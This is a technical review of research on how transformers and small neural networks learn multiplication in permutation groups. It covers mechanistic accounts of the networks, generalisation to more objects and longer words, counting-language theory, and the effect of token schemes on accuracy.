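Li and colleagues caution that the traces are "necessary, but not sufficient" for concluding that a model uses the corresponding algorithm, because a different computation could produce them too. For example, a model could leave the traces of a scan by combining longer and longer stretches of the word, but use different rules for different word lengths. This would fit Ebrahimi and colleagues' finding that transformers share little between lengths.

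### Where accuracy drops

The models were almost perfect on words up to about the training length, and then their accuracy fell steeply. Li and colleagues define the cutoff as the length at which accuracy falls below 98%. Parity and the full product had the same cutoff in associative models, but in parity-first models parity stayed accurate on longer words than the full product did. Associative models generally had longer cutoffs and tended to learn faster.

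A model that performed the scan exactly should have no difficulty with words slightly longer than 100 letters. Seven rounds are enough for 128 letters, and the scan then looks back at most 64 places, a distance that already occurs in the training words. Testing a model with rotary position encodings, such as Pythia, on words of 101 to 128 letters would therefore be a good test of how closely it follows the scan.

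### Steering a model towards one mechanism

A model's size had little effect on which mechanism it learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-first mechanisms, with or without pretraining on text. Pythia models tended to learn the associative mechanism if they were pretrained and the parity-first one if they were not.

Li and colleagues could also influence which algorithm a model learned by first training it on another task. Training on parity alone made models of both families parity-first, including pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have become associative. They also trained models to predict the next token in artificial documents made of S_3 elements. When each document mixed four "topics", each with its own set of common elements, models that started untrained always became associative. Documents of uniformly random elements had no effect.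 The topic documents contain no information about multiplication, so their effect is harder to explain than that of the parity task.

Training on gradually longer words did not favour either mechanism. Of five GPT-2 models trained on S_3 words of 10, 25, 50 and then 100 letters, two learned the associative mechanism and three learned the parity-first one. Li and colleagues report that the associative models could generalise from 25 letters to 50, while the others could not. Most transformers do worse at twice their training length, but only two models showed this result.

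### Multiplying two elements with matrices

A single product is easier to analyse than a long word. S_5 has only 14,400 products of two elements, and a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons can learn all of them by training on a subset. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that such networks compute these products by multiplying matrices.

A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to multiplying the elements. For example, the 5 × 5 matrices of 0s and 1s that rearrange a list of five numbers form a representation of S_5. This representation splits into a one-dimensional part and a four-dimensional part, called the standard representation, because rearranging the numbers never changes their sum. The standard representation is irreducible, meaning it cannot be split further. Another irreducible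 representation of S_5 is the sign, which assigns +1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones.

In the proposed algorithm, the network converts a and b into matrices and multiplies them. It then scores each possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for abc⁻¹. With the 5 × 5 matrices, the trace is the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place. This number is 5 for the correct answer and at most 3 for any other.

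Chughtai and colleagues found that the sign and standard representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in one network's output scores. They sorted its neurons into 7 for the sign, 119 for the standard representation and 2 that were never active. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that corresponded to the standard matrix of ab raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. But that part made up only 11.3% of the variation in the standard neurons, and most of the rest depended on a or b alone. Whether the neurons "multiply matrices" is therefore a matter of interpretation.

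### Multiplying two elements with cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same type of network on S_5 and S_6 but found no evidence of matrix multiplication beyond multiplying signs. In their account, neurons test whether the product belongs to particular cosets. A coset is the set obtained by multiplying every element of a subgroup by one fixed element. For example, the 24 permutations in S_5 that leave the object in place 1 where it is form a subgroup, and the 24 that move it to place 5 form one of its cosets.

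A neuron can test whether the product of two permutations is in this coset, meaning that it moves the object in place 1 to place 5. The neuron gives places 1 to 5 the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It takes the value of the place where the first permutation puts the object from place 1, and subtracts the value of the place from which the second permutation moves an object to place 5. The result is 0 exactly when these two places are the same, which is when the product is in the coset.

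Suppose the first permutation moves the object from place 1 to place 3. If the second moves an object from place 3 to place 5, the result is 0 − 0 = 0. If it moves one from place 2 to place 5 instead, the result is 0 − 2 = −2. The neuron's activation function, ReLU, turns negative numbers into 0, so this neuron outputs 0 in both cases. A second neuron with the opposite signs outputs 2 in the second case, which distinguishes it from the first. Tests for all 25 combinations of starting place and final place together determine the product.

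Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S_5. In 126 of them, removing the neurons that did not follow this kind of coset pattern had no effect on accuracy. Flipping the sign of one permutation's contribution to the neurons reduced accuracy to 0%, but flipping both left it at 100%, as expected if the two contributions have to cancel. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, so that one neuron could register both positive and negative results, made the loss much smaller.

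We cannot tell the two accounts apart from the network's output scores. If the network scores each c by how many of the 25 cosets contain both c and ab, the score is the number of objects that c and ab send to the same place. That number is also the trace of the 5 × 5 matrix in the other account.

### Attempts to decide between the accounts

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argued that both earlier accounts were right about individual neurons but did not fully explain how the neurons work together. In their account, the weights are based on a small set of vectors that the representation's matrices permute. For the standard representation of S_5, these can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A neuron built from such vectors uses a single irreducible representation and is also constant on cosets.

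This account explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation of S_5, the standard one multiplied by the sign, less often than the standard one itself, a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Wu and colleagues' circuit needs one neuron for each pair of vectors, so the standard representation, with at least five vectors, needs at least 25 neurons, while the other, with at least ten, needs at least 100.

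To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned them into programs that prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. Checking all 14,400 products gives the exact accuracy, but a good explanation should make a faster proof possible. They trained 100 networks on S_5. Checking every product took 2.20 seconds per network, while the program based on their own explanation took 0.75 seconds. That program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks but gave no guarantee for about half. The program based on the coset explanation gave no guarantee for any network.

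When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks for which their program failed, they found that many did differ from their explanation. A failed proof alone does not refute the explanation, because the program's assumptions may have been needlessly pessimistic. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not be using the coset algorithm and got results in the same direction as before, so those interventions are only weak evidence that a network uses the coset algorithm.

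A later proof, in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), explains why neurons specialise in single representations. It covers two-layer networks that square each neuron's input and train on the whole multiplication table of any finite group. With probability one, each neuron converges to a single irreducible representation and its complex conjugate. The proof does not establish how ReLU networks combine their neurons, and because training covers the whole table, it does not address generalisation to unseen products.

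### Has such a network learned the group?

A network that gets all 14,400 products right has learned the multiplication table of S_5, but its accuracy does not show how it computes them. Networks that differ only in their random starting weights can use different representations. Across 50 such runs, Chughtai and colleagues found that most networks used two representations, usually the sign and the standard one, but some used more. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that two networks with equally low training loss can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, depending on which algorithm training produced, and that researchers can still discover which representations a network uses only after training.

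In both the matrix and the coset accounts, the network learns separate weights for each of the 120 elements of S_5. It has none for elements of S_6 that move the sixth object, so even a complete explanation of how it multiplies in S_5 would not show that it could multiply in S_6. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) extends this research to an infinite group, where a network cannot have separate weights for every element. It trains transformers on normal forms, which are standard ways of writing each element as a word.

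Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, looked for more general knowledge of group structure. They trained small transformers and simpler networks to multiply two elements in cyclic groups (addition modulo n), in S_4, S_5 and S_6, and in the symmetry groups of regular polygons. They then tested for three basic concepts:

| Concept | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
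|---|---|---|
| Commutativity, in cyclic groups | Networks often gave the same answer to ab and ba before they had learned the correct one | Agreement was above chance but limited if training had left out a or b |
| Identity element e | None | Networks learned products with e no sooner than others, and could not compute ge if g was new |
| Subgroups | Probes could often tell whether both inputs belonged to a subgroup, and did worse on random sets of the same size | Results varied widely between runs, and networks learned products within a subgroup no sooner than others |

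The identity test with new elements is very demanding. The input g and the answer g have separate weights, and a network that has never seen g cannot link the two. These networks also have no built-in way to copy a symbol from input to output, which is all the test requires once the role of e is known. Their failure therefore does not show that they treat e like any other element. The commutativity result, in contrast, could overstate what a transformer learned about the group. A transformer represents ab and ba with the same two token vectors, apart from position, so some agreement between its answers could come from its design.

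The subgroup results show how much equally accurate networks can differ. Probes could detect the subgroup A_5 in transformers that took more than 100 passes through the training data to learn S_5, but not in those that learned it within 20 to 50 passes. Kvinge and colleagues suggest that slower training may lead to cleaner solutions, but they did not test this explanation separately.

### From two elements to many

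In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) connected the work on two elements with the work on longer words. They asked how large a network must be to multiply k elements, and in what order it learns the representations.

A two-layer network that receives all k elements at once needs a width that grows exponentially with k. For addition modulo n, their construction needs

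(k + 1) × 2^(k−1) × ⌊n/2⌋

neurons, where ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down. For addition modulo 10, this is 30 neurons for two numbers, 480 for five and 28,160 for ten. Experiments with 2,205 training runs on cyclic groups were consistent with this formula. For S_5, their general construction uses 7,140 neurons for two elements and 97,888 for three.

These numbers are for networks that reproduce the target output exactly, which takes every representation of the group. A network that only has to score the correct answer highest can be much smaller, as the 128-neuron networks for S_5 show, so the formula doesn't set a minimum size for networks that always answer correctly.

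Marchetti and colleagues also showed that two-layer networks learn one representation at a time and tend to start with those of low dimension. If each group element has its own input coordinate, the initial pull towards a representation of dimension d is proportional to d^(−(k−1)/2), where k is the number of elements multiplied. In S_5, the sign representation has dimension 1 and the standard representation has dimension 4, so the pull towards the sign is 2^(k−1) times as strong. This ratio is 2 for two elements and 512 for ten.

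The sign is the same as parity, so this theory predicts that networks learn parity first, and that this bias is stronger for longer words. Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned the sign first, as did the parity-first transformers. The associative transformers learned parity and the full product together, so the theory does not hold for all transformers.

Deeper networks can avoid the exponential growth by reusing a network that multiplies two elements. A recurrent network can apply it k − 1 times in a row, and a network with about log2 k layers can apply it in a tree. For a given group, the recurrent network's width does not depend on k. Marchetti and colleagues constructed weights for both designs but did not prove that training finds them. They found some evidence for the recurrent design when they trained recurrent networks on a commutative group. The weights that carry the state from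 one step to the next split into nearly separate blocks for different representations, as in their construction.

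## Can a model trained on small groups solve larger or unseen ones?

In at least one experiment, a transformer trained on small groups also solved word problems in larger ones. Petschack, Garbali and de Gier trained it on words that move at most ten of 25 objects, and it was almost always right on words that can move all 25. Another model can infer the multiplication rule of an unfamiliar group from examples, but the unfamiliar groups were no larger than those in training. Theory suggests that transformers should generalise better to more objects than to longer words.

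### From 10 objects to 25

To make a training word, Petschack and colleagues start with a word in S_10. They then draw a random permutation σ of the numbers 1 to 25 and replace every place number i with σ(i).

A smaller version of this experiment would train a model on three objects and test it on five, with four swaps per word. For example, the three-object word (1 2), (2 3), (1 3), (1 2) turns ABC into CAB. The table shows two ways to relabel this word, along with a test word that moves all five objects.

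| Word | Swaps | Tokens | Effect on ABCDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: 1, 2, 3 become 4, 1, 5 | (4 1), (1 5), (4 5), (4 1) | 3, 20, 23, 3 | D B C E A |
| Training: 1, 2, 3 become 2, 3, 5 | (2 3), (3 5), (2 5), (2 3) | 11, 22, 21, 11 | A E B D C |
| Test | (1 2), (3 4), (2 5), (1 3) | 5, 17, 21, 10 | D E B C A |

The model's input uses a separate token for each ordered pair of places. With five places, the token for (i j) is i − 1 + 5(j − 1), so (4 1) is token 3 and (1 4), which is the same swap, is token 15. Nothing in the input indicates that these two tokens have the same effect.

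With 25 places there are 625 such tokens. They cover 300 swaps, each in two orders, and 25 pairs that name the same place twice and so do nothing. These 25 pairs are necessary because 24 real swaps always give an even permutation, so without them half of the group could not be reached. The answer uses another 25 tokens, one per object. Two extra tokens, including a separator between word and answer, bring the vocabulary to 652.

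The transformer has five blocks with six attention heads each and represents every token as a vector of 402 numbers, which gives about ten million parameters if its inner layers have the usual width. A custom attention mask lets all the letters of the word attend to one another, while each answer token can attend only to the word and to the answer so far. In ordinary GPT-style models, tokens cannot attend to later ones, even within the word.

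Training used 8 million words. There are about 3.3 million ways to choose ten places out of 25, so each choice came up only two or three times on average. About 4.7 trillion permutations of 25 objects move ten or fewer of them, so training covered only a tiny fraction of the answers such words can have.

### What was new in the test

Because σ is random and every word has 24 letters, any of the 625 letters can appear at any position in a training word, and any object can appear at any of the 25 positions in the answer. The test therefore uses no untrained position or token vectors, unlike many tests on longer words.

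Test words differ from training words in how many different places a single word involves. Any five swaps could have occurred together in a training word, because they involve at most ten places. A test word of 24 random letters involves about 21 places, and no training word involves that many.

The training and test answers also differ in how many objects they move. If the letters are random, a typical training answer leaves about 16 of the 25 objects in place, because 15 cannot move and one of the other ten usually returns to where it started. A typical test answer leaves only about four in place, or one if all permutations of 25 objects are equally likely. A model that left every object in place would therefore get 64% of objects right in training and at most 17% in the test, so near-perfect test accuracy cannot come from leaving objects in place.

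### Swaps of neighbours only

The relabelling trick does not work if only neighbouring objects may swap places, because replacing 1 and 2 with 4 and 19 turns an allowed swap into a forbidden one. For this version of the task, Petschack and colleagues trained on words built from S_10 and tested on S_16. They used 120 letters per word, the number of neighbouring swaps needed to reverse a row of 16 objects.

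They first tried a single window, which shifts the whole ten-object word along the row. The swaps (1 2) to (9 10) might become (4 5) to (12 13). The trained model did badly on the larger group. They attribute this to the transformer being "lazy", meaning that it learns S_10 and how to locate the window but never learns to handle the full row.

This explanation is plausible because a ten-place window fits into a row of 16 in only seven ways. With 120 letters drawn from nine swaps, each swap occurs about 13 times, so the letters in a word make its window easy to identify. Some pairs of letters, such as (1 2) and (10 11), also never occur together in a training word.

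They solve this by using several windows within the row of ten places. They write 10 as a random sum of parts no smaller than three, such as 3 + 3 + 4, and place a window of each size somewhere in the row, allowing overlaps. They then assign each of the 120 letters to a random window. The minimum of three ensures that every window has at least two neighbouring swaps, whose order matters.

Suppose the windows cover places 2–4, 8–10 and 12–15. The word then mixes three separate shuffles, and the model has to determine which letters affect which objects. If two windows share a place, objects can pass from one to the other. The sizes 3, 3 and 4 alone allow more than a thousand placements, compared with seven for the single window, and the same word can contain swaps that are far apart. The model trained on this data was about as accurate on 16 objects as the other model was on 25.

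| | Any two places | Neighbours only |
|---|---|---|
| Objects that can move in training | 10 of 25 | 10 of 16 |
| Objects that can move in the test | 25 | 16 |
| Letters per word | 24 | 120 |
| Words in the dataset | 8 million | 16 million |
| Vocabulary | 652 tokens | 34 tokens |
| Context length | 50 tokens | 136 tokens |
| Test accuracy | Nearly 100% | Similar |

The training words may move slightly more objects than the table indicates. The published formula selects a swap by adding a remainder to the window's offset. A window of size three has the remainders 0, 1 and 2, so it can produce three neighbouring swaps, which affect four places. Taken literally, the formula allows three windows to move up to 13 objects. This may be a mistake in the description, but going from 13 objects to 16 would be a much smaller step than going from 10 to 16.

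Both models have five blocks. A scan takes five rounds for 24 letters but seven for 120, so the model for neighbouring swaps cannot be doing one round per block, although a block might combine more than two stretches at once.

Petschack and colleagues stopped at 16 objects because training time grows with the square of the word length. Reversing a row of 25 objects takes 300 swaps of neighbouring objects, so training would take about six times as long as with 16. They expect the method to work on larger groups with more training, but have not tested this.

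### How the choice of test words affects the result

Petschack and colleagues do not specify how they drew the test words. For general swaps, the method probably makes little difference to whether the answers are new, because both random letters and uniformly random permutations move far more than ten objects on average. Random letters move about 21, and uniformly random permutations move about 24.

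The choice matters more for neighbouring swaps, because no training word can then move an object more than ten places along the row. If the test answers are uniformly random permutations of 16 objects, about 12% of objects have to travel further than that, so a model that failed on all of them could get at most about 88% of objects right. If the test letters are random instead, objects move back and forth and well under 1% end up that far away, so a model that failed on all of those could still get more than 99% right. Near-perfect accuracy is therefore much stronger evidence of generalisation when the test answers are uniformly random.

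The larger group was also only a partly blind test. Petschack and colleagues designed the partitioned windows after the single window had failed on it, and they kept the first model settings that worked. With so many possible test words, these choices are unlikely to explain accuracy near 100%, but the result does depend on a training distribution designed to produce it. Someone who tried only the single window would have concluded that the transformer could not generalise to more objects.

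### What the embeddings look like

The learned vectors for tokens and positions, called embeddings, give some clues to what the model learned. Petschack and colleagues compared the directions of every pair of vectors. In the model for general swaps, the tokens for (i j) and (j i) had matching vectors, so the model learned that they are the same swap. Swaps that share a place, such as (3 7) and (3 12), also had strongly related vectors. No swap had a special status, as expected with random relabelling.

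The position vectors are harder to interpret. Neighbouring positions in the word had similar vectors, but so did some positions further apart, and Petschack and colleagues had no good explanation for this. Positions in the answer showed no such structure. In the model for neighbouring swaps, the position vectors for the 120 letters formed blocks, but these did not always appear when the researchers changed the group size.

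The token vectors suggest that the model encodes a swap by the two places it involves, which would help it process unfamiliar combinations of swaps. They do not show how the model combines 24 swaps into an answer. Petschack and colleagues say it is an open question whether their models found a general algorithm, and leave analysis of the models' internal workings to future research.

### Other models trained on several group sizes

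No published work seems to replicate the results on S_16 and S_25. The closest later experiment is in *PermuFormer* (Kvinge, 2026), which trained a 75-million-parameter transformer on 306 tasks with permutations of 2 to 11 objects. The tasks include multiplying permutations, finding inverses and translating between notations. On a sample of 50 problems at each size, the model got 100% right for 5 and 8 objects and 92% for 11.

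All three sizes appear in training, so these scores do not measure generalisation to larger groups. Kvinge describes the two projects as complementary, since PermuFormer aims at new tasks within a fixed range of sizes. Each PermuFormer problem begins with a token for the number of objects, so a problem with 12 objects would begin with a token that never appeared in training. Petschack and colleagues avoided this obstacle by using the notation of S_25 throughout.

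### A theory of growing vocabularies

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that, under idealised assumptions about training, transformers generalise to longer inputs on any task with a program in the counting language C-RASP. C-RASP assumes a fixed set of symbols, but more objects usually mean more symbols. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) extends the language to C\*-RASP and the theory to inputs with more objects than in training.

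C\*-RASP divides symbols into a fixed set, such as the names of actions, and an unlimited, numbered supply of object names. A program can only test whether two symbols match or whether their numbers differ by a fixed amount, so it can't test whether a symbol is object 7. To check that the action "pick up ball 7 in room 2" is possible in a plan, a program can look for an earlier statement that places the same ball in the same room, and the same comparison works for ball 700.

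A real transformer still needs a trained vector for ball 700. Sarrof and colleagues solve this with random offsets. If training plans have 100 objects and test plans have 200, the objects in a training plan might be numbered 1 to 100 or 64 to 163. Every number from 1 to 200 then appears in training, although no single plan uses all of them. The random relabelling of ten objects into 25 has much the same effect, but it scatters the chosen numbers instead of keeping them in sequence.

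Their main theorem is about an idealised learner that picks the simplest transformer that is correct on all inputs up to length n/2 with at most n/2 object names. The learner picks only from transformers whose internal interactions depend only on differences between positions or object numbers. If a C\*-RASP program exists for the task, then for every sufficiently large n the chosen transformer is also correct up to length n. The theorem covers transformers with learned position vectors or no position vectors, but not rotary encodings, and it doesn't guarantee that ordinary training finds the same solution.

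### What the theory implies for group words

Like C-RASP, C\*-RASP cannot express parity, which almost every group word task with swaps requires. In a word made of (1 2) and (3 4), for example, object 1 ends where it started exactly when (1 2) occurs an even number of times. The prediction that transformers without written steps will fail on sufficiently long words therefore still holds, with or without extra objects.

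The theory does not predict failure when the number of objects grows and the word length stays fixed. An object's current place is either its starting place or one of the places named in the word. With 24 swaps there are at most 48 named places, so a program could follow the object by checking a fixed list of possible matches. This argument assumes a separate token for each place. Petschack and colleagues used one token per swap, so the theory does not strictly cover their model, but it fits both their result and the failure of Ebrahimi and colleagues' transformers on words of twice the training length.

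One of the planning tasks in the experiments by Sarrof and colleagues, the puzzle Lights Out, is a group word problem. Pressing a light on a 5 × 5 grid toggles it and its neighbours, and the aim is to turn all the lights off. A list of presses is a word in a commutative group, because a light's final state depends only on whether an even or odd number of presses affected it. The researchers trained GPT-2-style models to judge whether plans of 11 to 100 presses solve the puzzle, and tested them on plans of 101 to 200 presses. The models did no better than chance on the longer plans.

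Accuracy was nearly perfect when each action also specified whether the lights it would toggle were currently on or off. A corner light has two neighbours, so pressing it becomes eight separate actions, one for each on/off combination of the three lights. The model no longer needs parity, because it can compare how often a light was turned on with how often it was turned off. Sarrof and colleagues call such a problem well-formed, because every listed effect changes something, and prove that all well-formed planning problems have C\*-RASP programs.

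The equivalent for a group word would be to write "move A from place 1 to place 3 and C from place 3 to place 1" instead of (1 3). Counting arrivals and departures would then give the final arrangement, but writing the word this way already requires tracking the objects.

### More objects or longer plans?

Sarrof and colleagues also ran one test that kept plans at 100 actions and increased the number of objects, and another that fixed the number of objects and lengthened the plans. They used two domains: Heavy Grippers, in which a robot carries balls between rooms, and Colors, in which actions add coloured balls to bags or remove them.

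| Domain and rules | More objects, same plan length | Longer plans, same number of objects |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy Grippers, well-formed | Accurate | Accurate |
| Heavy Grippers, actions never undo anything | Accurate, with a slight decline | Accurate, with a slight decline |
| Colors, well-formed | Accurate | Accurate |
| Colors, redundant actions allowed | Accuracy declines | Accuracy declines |

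Colors is harder when redundant actions are allowed. Adding red to a bag that already contains red changes nothing, so counting additions and removals no longer gives the right answer, and the model must find the last action that affected red. C\*-RASP cannot express this search either.

In the last row, the same rules that made longer plans difficult also made plans with more objects difficult, so adding objects cannot be assumed to be harmless in itself. But the test for Colors covers only 13 to 15 objects, so it provides little evidence about large increases. These models also only had to output one token judging whether a plan was correct, while the model tested on S_25 had to write out a whole permutation.

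### New symbols for longer words

A growing vocabulary can also help with length if the model writes out its intermediate steps. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, proved that with a fixed vocabulary, every yes-or-no task whose written steps a C-RASP program can produce is in TC0. If TC0 and NC1 differ, this excludes the word problem for S_5. A transformer with a fixed vocabulary can express a solution for S_5 by writing out steps, but according to this theory, training on short words should not produce a solution that works at every length.

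The limit disappears if the vocabulary grows with the input. Kraus and colleagues give every position a unique label, called a signpost, and have the model repeat the relevant label as it works. The model also writes each change as an old value and a new value, so it can find the current value by counting changes. They proved that a C\*-RASP program with both features can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The number of steps the program writes grows only in proportion to the machine's running time plus the input length.

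They tested the idea on S_5 with six-layer GPT-2 models, trained on words of up to 30 letters and tested on words of up to 60. With signposts alone, accuracy stayed good up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the old and new values helped further. Models with neither generalised much less well. Random offsets ensured that the vectors for the labels and positions needed in longer words had been trained.

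This supports the earlier suspicion that transformers with written steps fail on longer words because they lose track of which letter comes next. Labels let the model find that letter by its label instead of by distance. The results may somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Kraus and colleagues report the best three random seeds, which they chose using validation data that included longer words.

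Signposts also helped pretrained language models without extra training. Kraus and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 24B and Qwen2.5 7B five worked examples in the prompt, with ordinary numbers as signposts. On words of 10 to 30 letters in S_5, accuracy was generally higher with signposts, especially for longer words.

In all of these tests, the new symbols label steps, and there are always five objects. The same construction can in principle handle more objects, since a Turing machine can multiply permutations of any size. A direct test would give both the objects and the steps numbered names with random offsets, then increase the number of objects and the number of swaps separately.

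### Unseen groups of a familiar size

In the experiment by Todd and colleagues, the multiplication rule can be new, and the model has to infer it from examples. Each training sequence lists 200 products such as "ab = c", and the letters change meaning between sequences.

They trained a four-layer transformer on addition modulo 3 to 10 and on the symmetries of the triangle, square and pentagon. The largest of these groups have ten elements. A sequence can mix several groups, but uses at most 16 letters in total. There are exactly five groups with eight elements, apart from relabelling, and two of them, addition modulo 8 and the symmetries of the square, were in training. They tested the model on the other three, and it was almost perfect.

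A model can achieve high accuracy on new groups without a general method of multiplication, because the earlier products often reveal the answer. If "ab = c" has already appeared, the model can copy the answer to ab from it, and if the group is commutative, it can also use "ba = c". The model can also find the answer by elimination, because a group element never appears twice in the same row of the multiplication table. For example, if a group has the elements w, x, y and z, and the sequence has already shown that xw = y, xx = z and xy = w, then xz must be x.

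Todd and colleagues built separate test sets for these methods and for associativity, which combines three known products. If gh = y, xg = f and fh = z, then xy = x(gh) = (xg)h = fh = z.

| Information that gives the answer | After 50 products | After 100 products |
|---|---|---|
| The same product | 100% | 100% |
| The product in reverse order | 98% | 99% |
| Which element is the identity | 99% | 100% |
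| Enough products to eliminate every other answer | 97% | 92% |
| Three products to combine by associativity | 60.2% | 56.5% |

The model learned associativity last and was much worse at it than at anything else, and more context did not help. Interventions on the model's internal values confirmed that it uses the other methods. A single attention head does most of the copying, including from products in reverse order. In more than 97% of cases, this head promotes whichever answer it attends to, even in non-commutative groups, where that answer can be wrong.

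Among other kinds of multiplication table, accuracy was good for semigroups, which are associative but may lack an identity or inverses. It was lower for quasigroups, which allow elimination but need not be associative, and very poor for tables with no required structure. The model's methods therefore depend on regularities in the table, but they also work on some structures that are not groups.

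The weakness in associativity matters for group words because both the scan and written running products rely on associativity to combine several elements. A model that combines three known products correctly only about 60% of the time could not reliably multiply a long word this way. These tests also do not cover non-solvable groups, because the smallest, A_5, has 60 elements and the model has only 16 letters to name them.

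## How does the choice of tokens change the result?

The choice of tokens can determine whether a model can read or write elements of a larger group at all. It also changes how much shuffling a word of a given length contains, so scores from different token schemes are hard to compare. Few experiments on group words vary only the tokens, and some of the best evidence comes from related tasks.

### One word in several notations

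The swaps (1 3), (3 5), (2 4), (1 2) turn ABCDE into DCEBA. A model could receive them in any of these forms:

| Scheme | Input | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One token per permutation | 54, 5, 14, 24 | 4 |
| One token per swap | 10, 22, 16, 5 | 4 |
| Two tokens per swap, naming places | 1 3, 3 5, 2 4, 1 2 | 8 |
| Two tokens per swap, naming objects | A C, A E, B D, C D | 8 |
| One token per adjacent swap | 1, 2, 1, 3, 4, 3, 2, 3, 2, 1 | 10 |
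| Program code | a, c = c, a, then three more lines | 32 |

The first scheme numbers all 120 permutations from 0 in dictionary order. The second uses the formula of Petschack and colleagues for five places. In the code, the variables a to e represent the places, and each name, comma, equals sign and line break counts as one token.

The word for a given shuffle depends on whether its tokens name places or objects. If we read the object pairs as place pairs, with A as 1, B as 2 and so on, they produce DCEBA only when applied in reverse order: (3 4), (2 4), (1 5), (1 3). Switching from places to objects therefore has the same effect as reading the word backwards.

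### What a sixth object costs

| Tokens stand for | S_5 | S_10 | S_25 | New tokens for a sixth object | Most tokens needed to reach an element of S_25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutations (n!) | 120 | 3,628,800 | 1.55 × 10^25 | 600 | 1 |
| Ordered pairs of places (n²) | 25 | 100 | 625 | 11 | 24 |
| Places or objects (n) | 5 | 10 | 25 | 1 | 48 |
| Adjacent swaps and the identity (n) | 5 | 10 | 25 | 1 | 300 |
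| Code symbols (n + 3) | 8 | 13 | 28 | 1 | 192 |

Using one token per permutation is practical only for small groups. If each token had a vector of 402 numbers, as in the S_25 model, the input vectors for S_10 would contain about 1.5 billion numbers, roughly 150 times as many as the entire S_25 model.

Every scheme in the table needs at least one new token for a sixth object. Designers can avoid this by reserving names for 25 objects and using all of them in training, as Petschack and colleagues did. They can also spell numbers in digits, or use a fixed number of generators. Swapping the first two objects and shifting the whole row by one place generate S_n for every n, so two tokens are enough. But a shift moves five objects in S_5 and six in S_6, so the model needs information about the size of the group, and the words become long.

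The schemes also differ in what the model has to learn. With one token per permutation, nothing in the input indicates that tokens 54 and 24 are both swaps, and the model has to learn a multiplication table with 14,400 entries. With one token per swap, it has to learn which swaps share a place, and it cannot interpret a swap that never occurred in training. If each place has its own token, the model can interpret a new swap because it has seen both places in other swaps, but it has to combine two tokens before it can apply the swap, and the input is twice as long. Adjacent swaps are few and simple, but moving an object across the row takes many of them.

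Petschack and colleagues say that other tokenisations are possible and that theirs worked best in their set-up, but they publish no figures for the alternatives, so we can't tell from their paper which of these schemes generalises best to more objects. Their result shows that one token per swap can work for S_25, but not that other schemes would do worse.

### How much work one letter contains

Experiments on S_5 may use different sets of tokens. Some allow only swaps and the identity, while others allow any permutation. Another option is 3-cycles, which move three objects round in a ring and are each equivalent to two swaps in a row.

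| Possible letters | Number of letters | Average swaps per letter | Swaps in 100 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps and the identity | 11 | 0.91 | 91 |
| 3-cycles | 20 | 2 | 200 |
| Any element of A_5 | 60 | 2.77 | 277 |
| Any element of S_5 | 120 | 2.72 | 272 |

Wang and colleagues use swaps and the identity for S_5 but 3-cycles for A_5. A test with 256 moves therefore contains about 233 swaps for S_5 and, counting each 3-cycle as two swaps, 512 for A_5.

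Recurrent models with a restricted update are especially sensitive to the choice of tokens. DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues can apply one swap per token. Trained on 32-letter words, a single layer fully learns S_5 if the letters are swaps and the identity. Accuracy drops substantially if some letters move three objects. If the letters can be any of the 120 permutations, even a five-layer model gets no words entirely right once they reach 30 letters. Adding three blank tokens after each letter gives the model four updates per letter, and the best five-layer run then works up to about 200 tokens, or 50 letters. The blanks contain no information about the product, so the improvement must come from the extra updates or from their effect on training.

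In theory, the choice of letters should matter less for a transformer that multiplies blocks in a tree, because after a few rounds the product of a block can be any element of the group, whichever letters are used. But the transformer still has to learn the first rounds, and it has more letters to learn if every permutation is allowed.

Restricting the letters can also reveal part of the answer. If every letter in a word swaps two elements, the word's length determines the parity of the product. Random identity letters, like those in Wang and colleagues' test, remove almost all of this information from long words.

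For these reasons, a model that handles 512 swaps has not necessarily done better than one that handles 200 arbitrary permutations. Counting swaps instead of letters helps, but the comparison is still rough, because a model that has memorised the multiplication table can apply a letter equal to many swaps as easily as a single swap.

### The same task in six notations

Kvinge compares six input notations more cleanly, although the task is not a word problem. Transformers had to compute the mHeight of a permutation of nine objects, a number that depends on every occurrence of a certain four-object pattern. The 12,159 training examples were spread evenly over three possible answers, so chance accuracy is about 33%. One set of models was trained from scratch, and the other started from PermuFormer, which had already learned to work with all six notations.

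| Input notation | Started untrained | Started from PermuFormer |
|---|---|---|
| One-line notation | 98.9% | 95.4% |
| Lehmer code | 92.3% | 94.9% |
| Inversion vector | 91.8% | 96.4% |
| Minimal-length word in adjacent swaps | 73.3% | 92.7% |
| RSK (two tables of numbers) | 64.1% | 92.2% |
| Cycles | 55.2% | 85.2% |

Every row uses the same architecture and task, but accuracy for models trained from scratch ranges from 55% to 99% depending on the notation. A low score in one notation is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot learn the underlying mathematics. With pretraining, the range shrinks to 11 percentage points, which suggests that much of the difficulty is in learning to read the notation.

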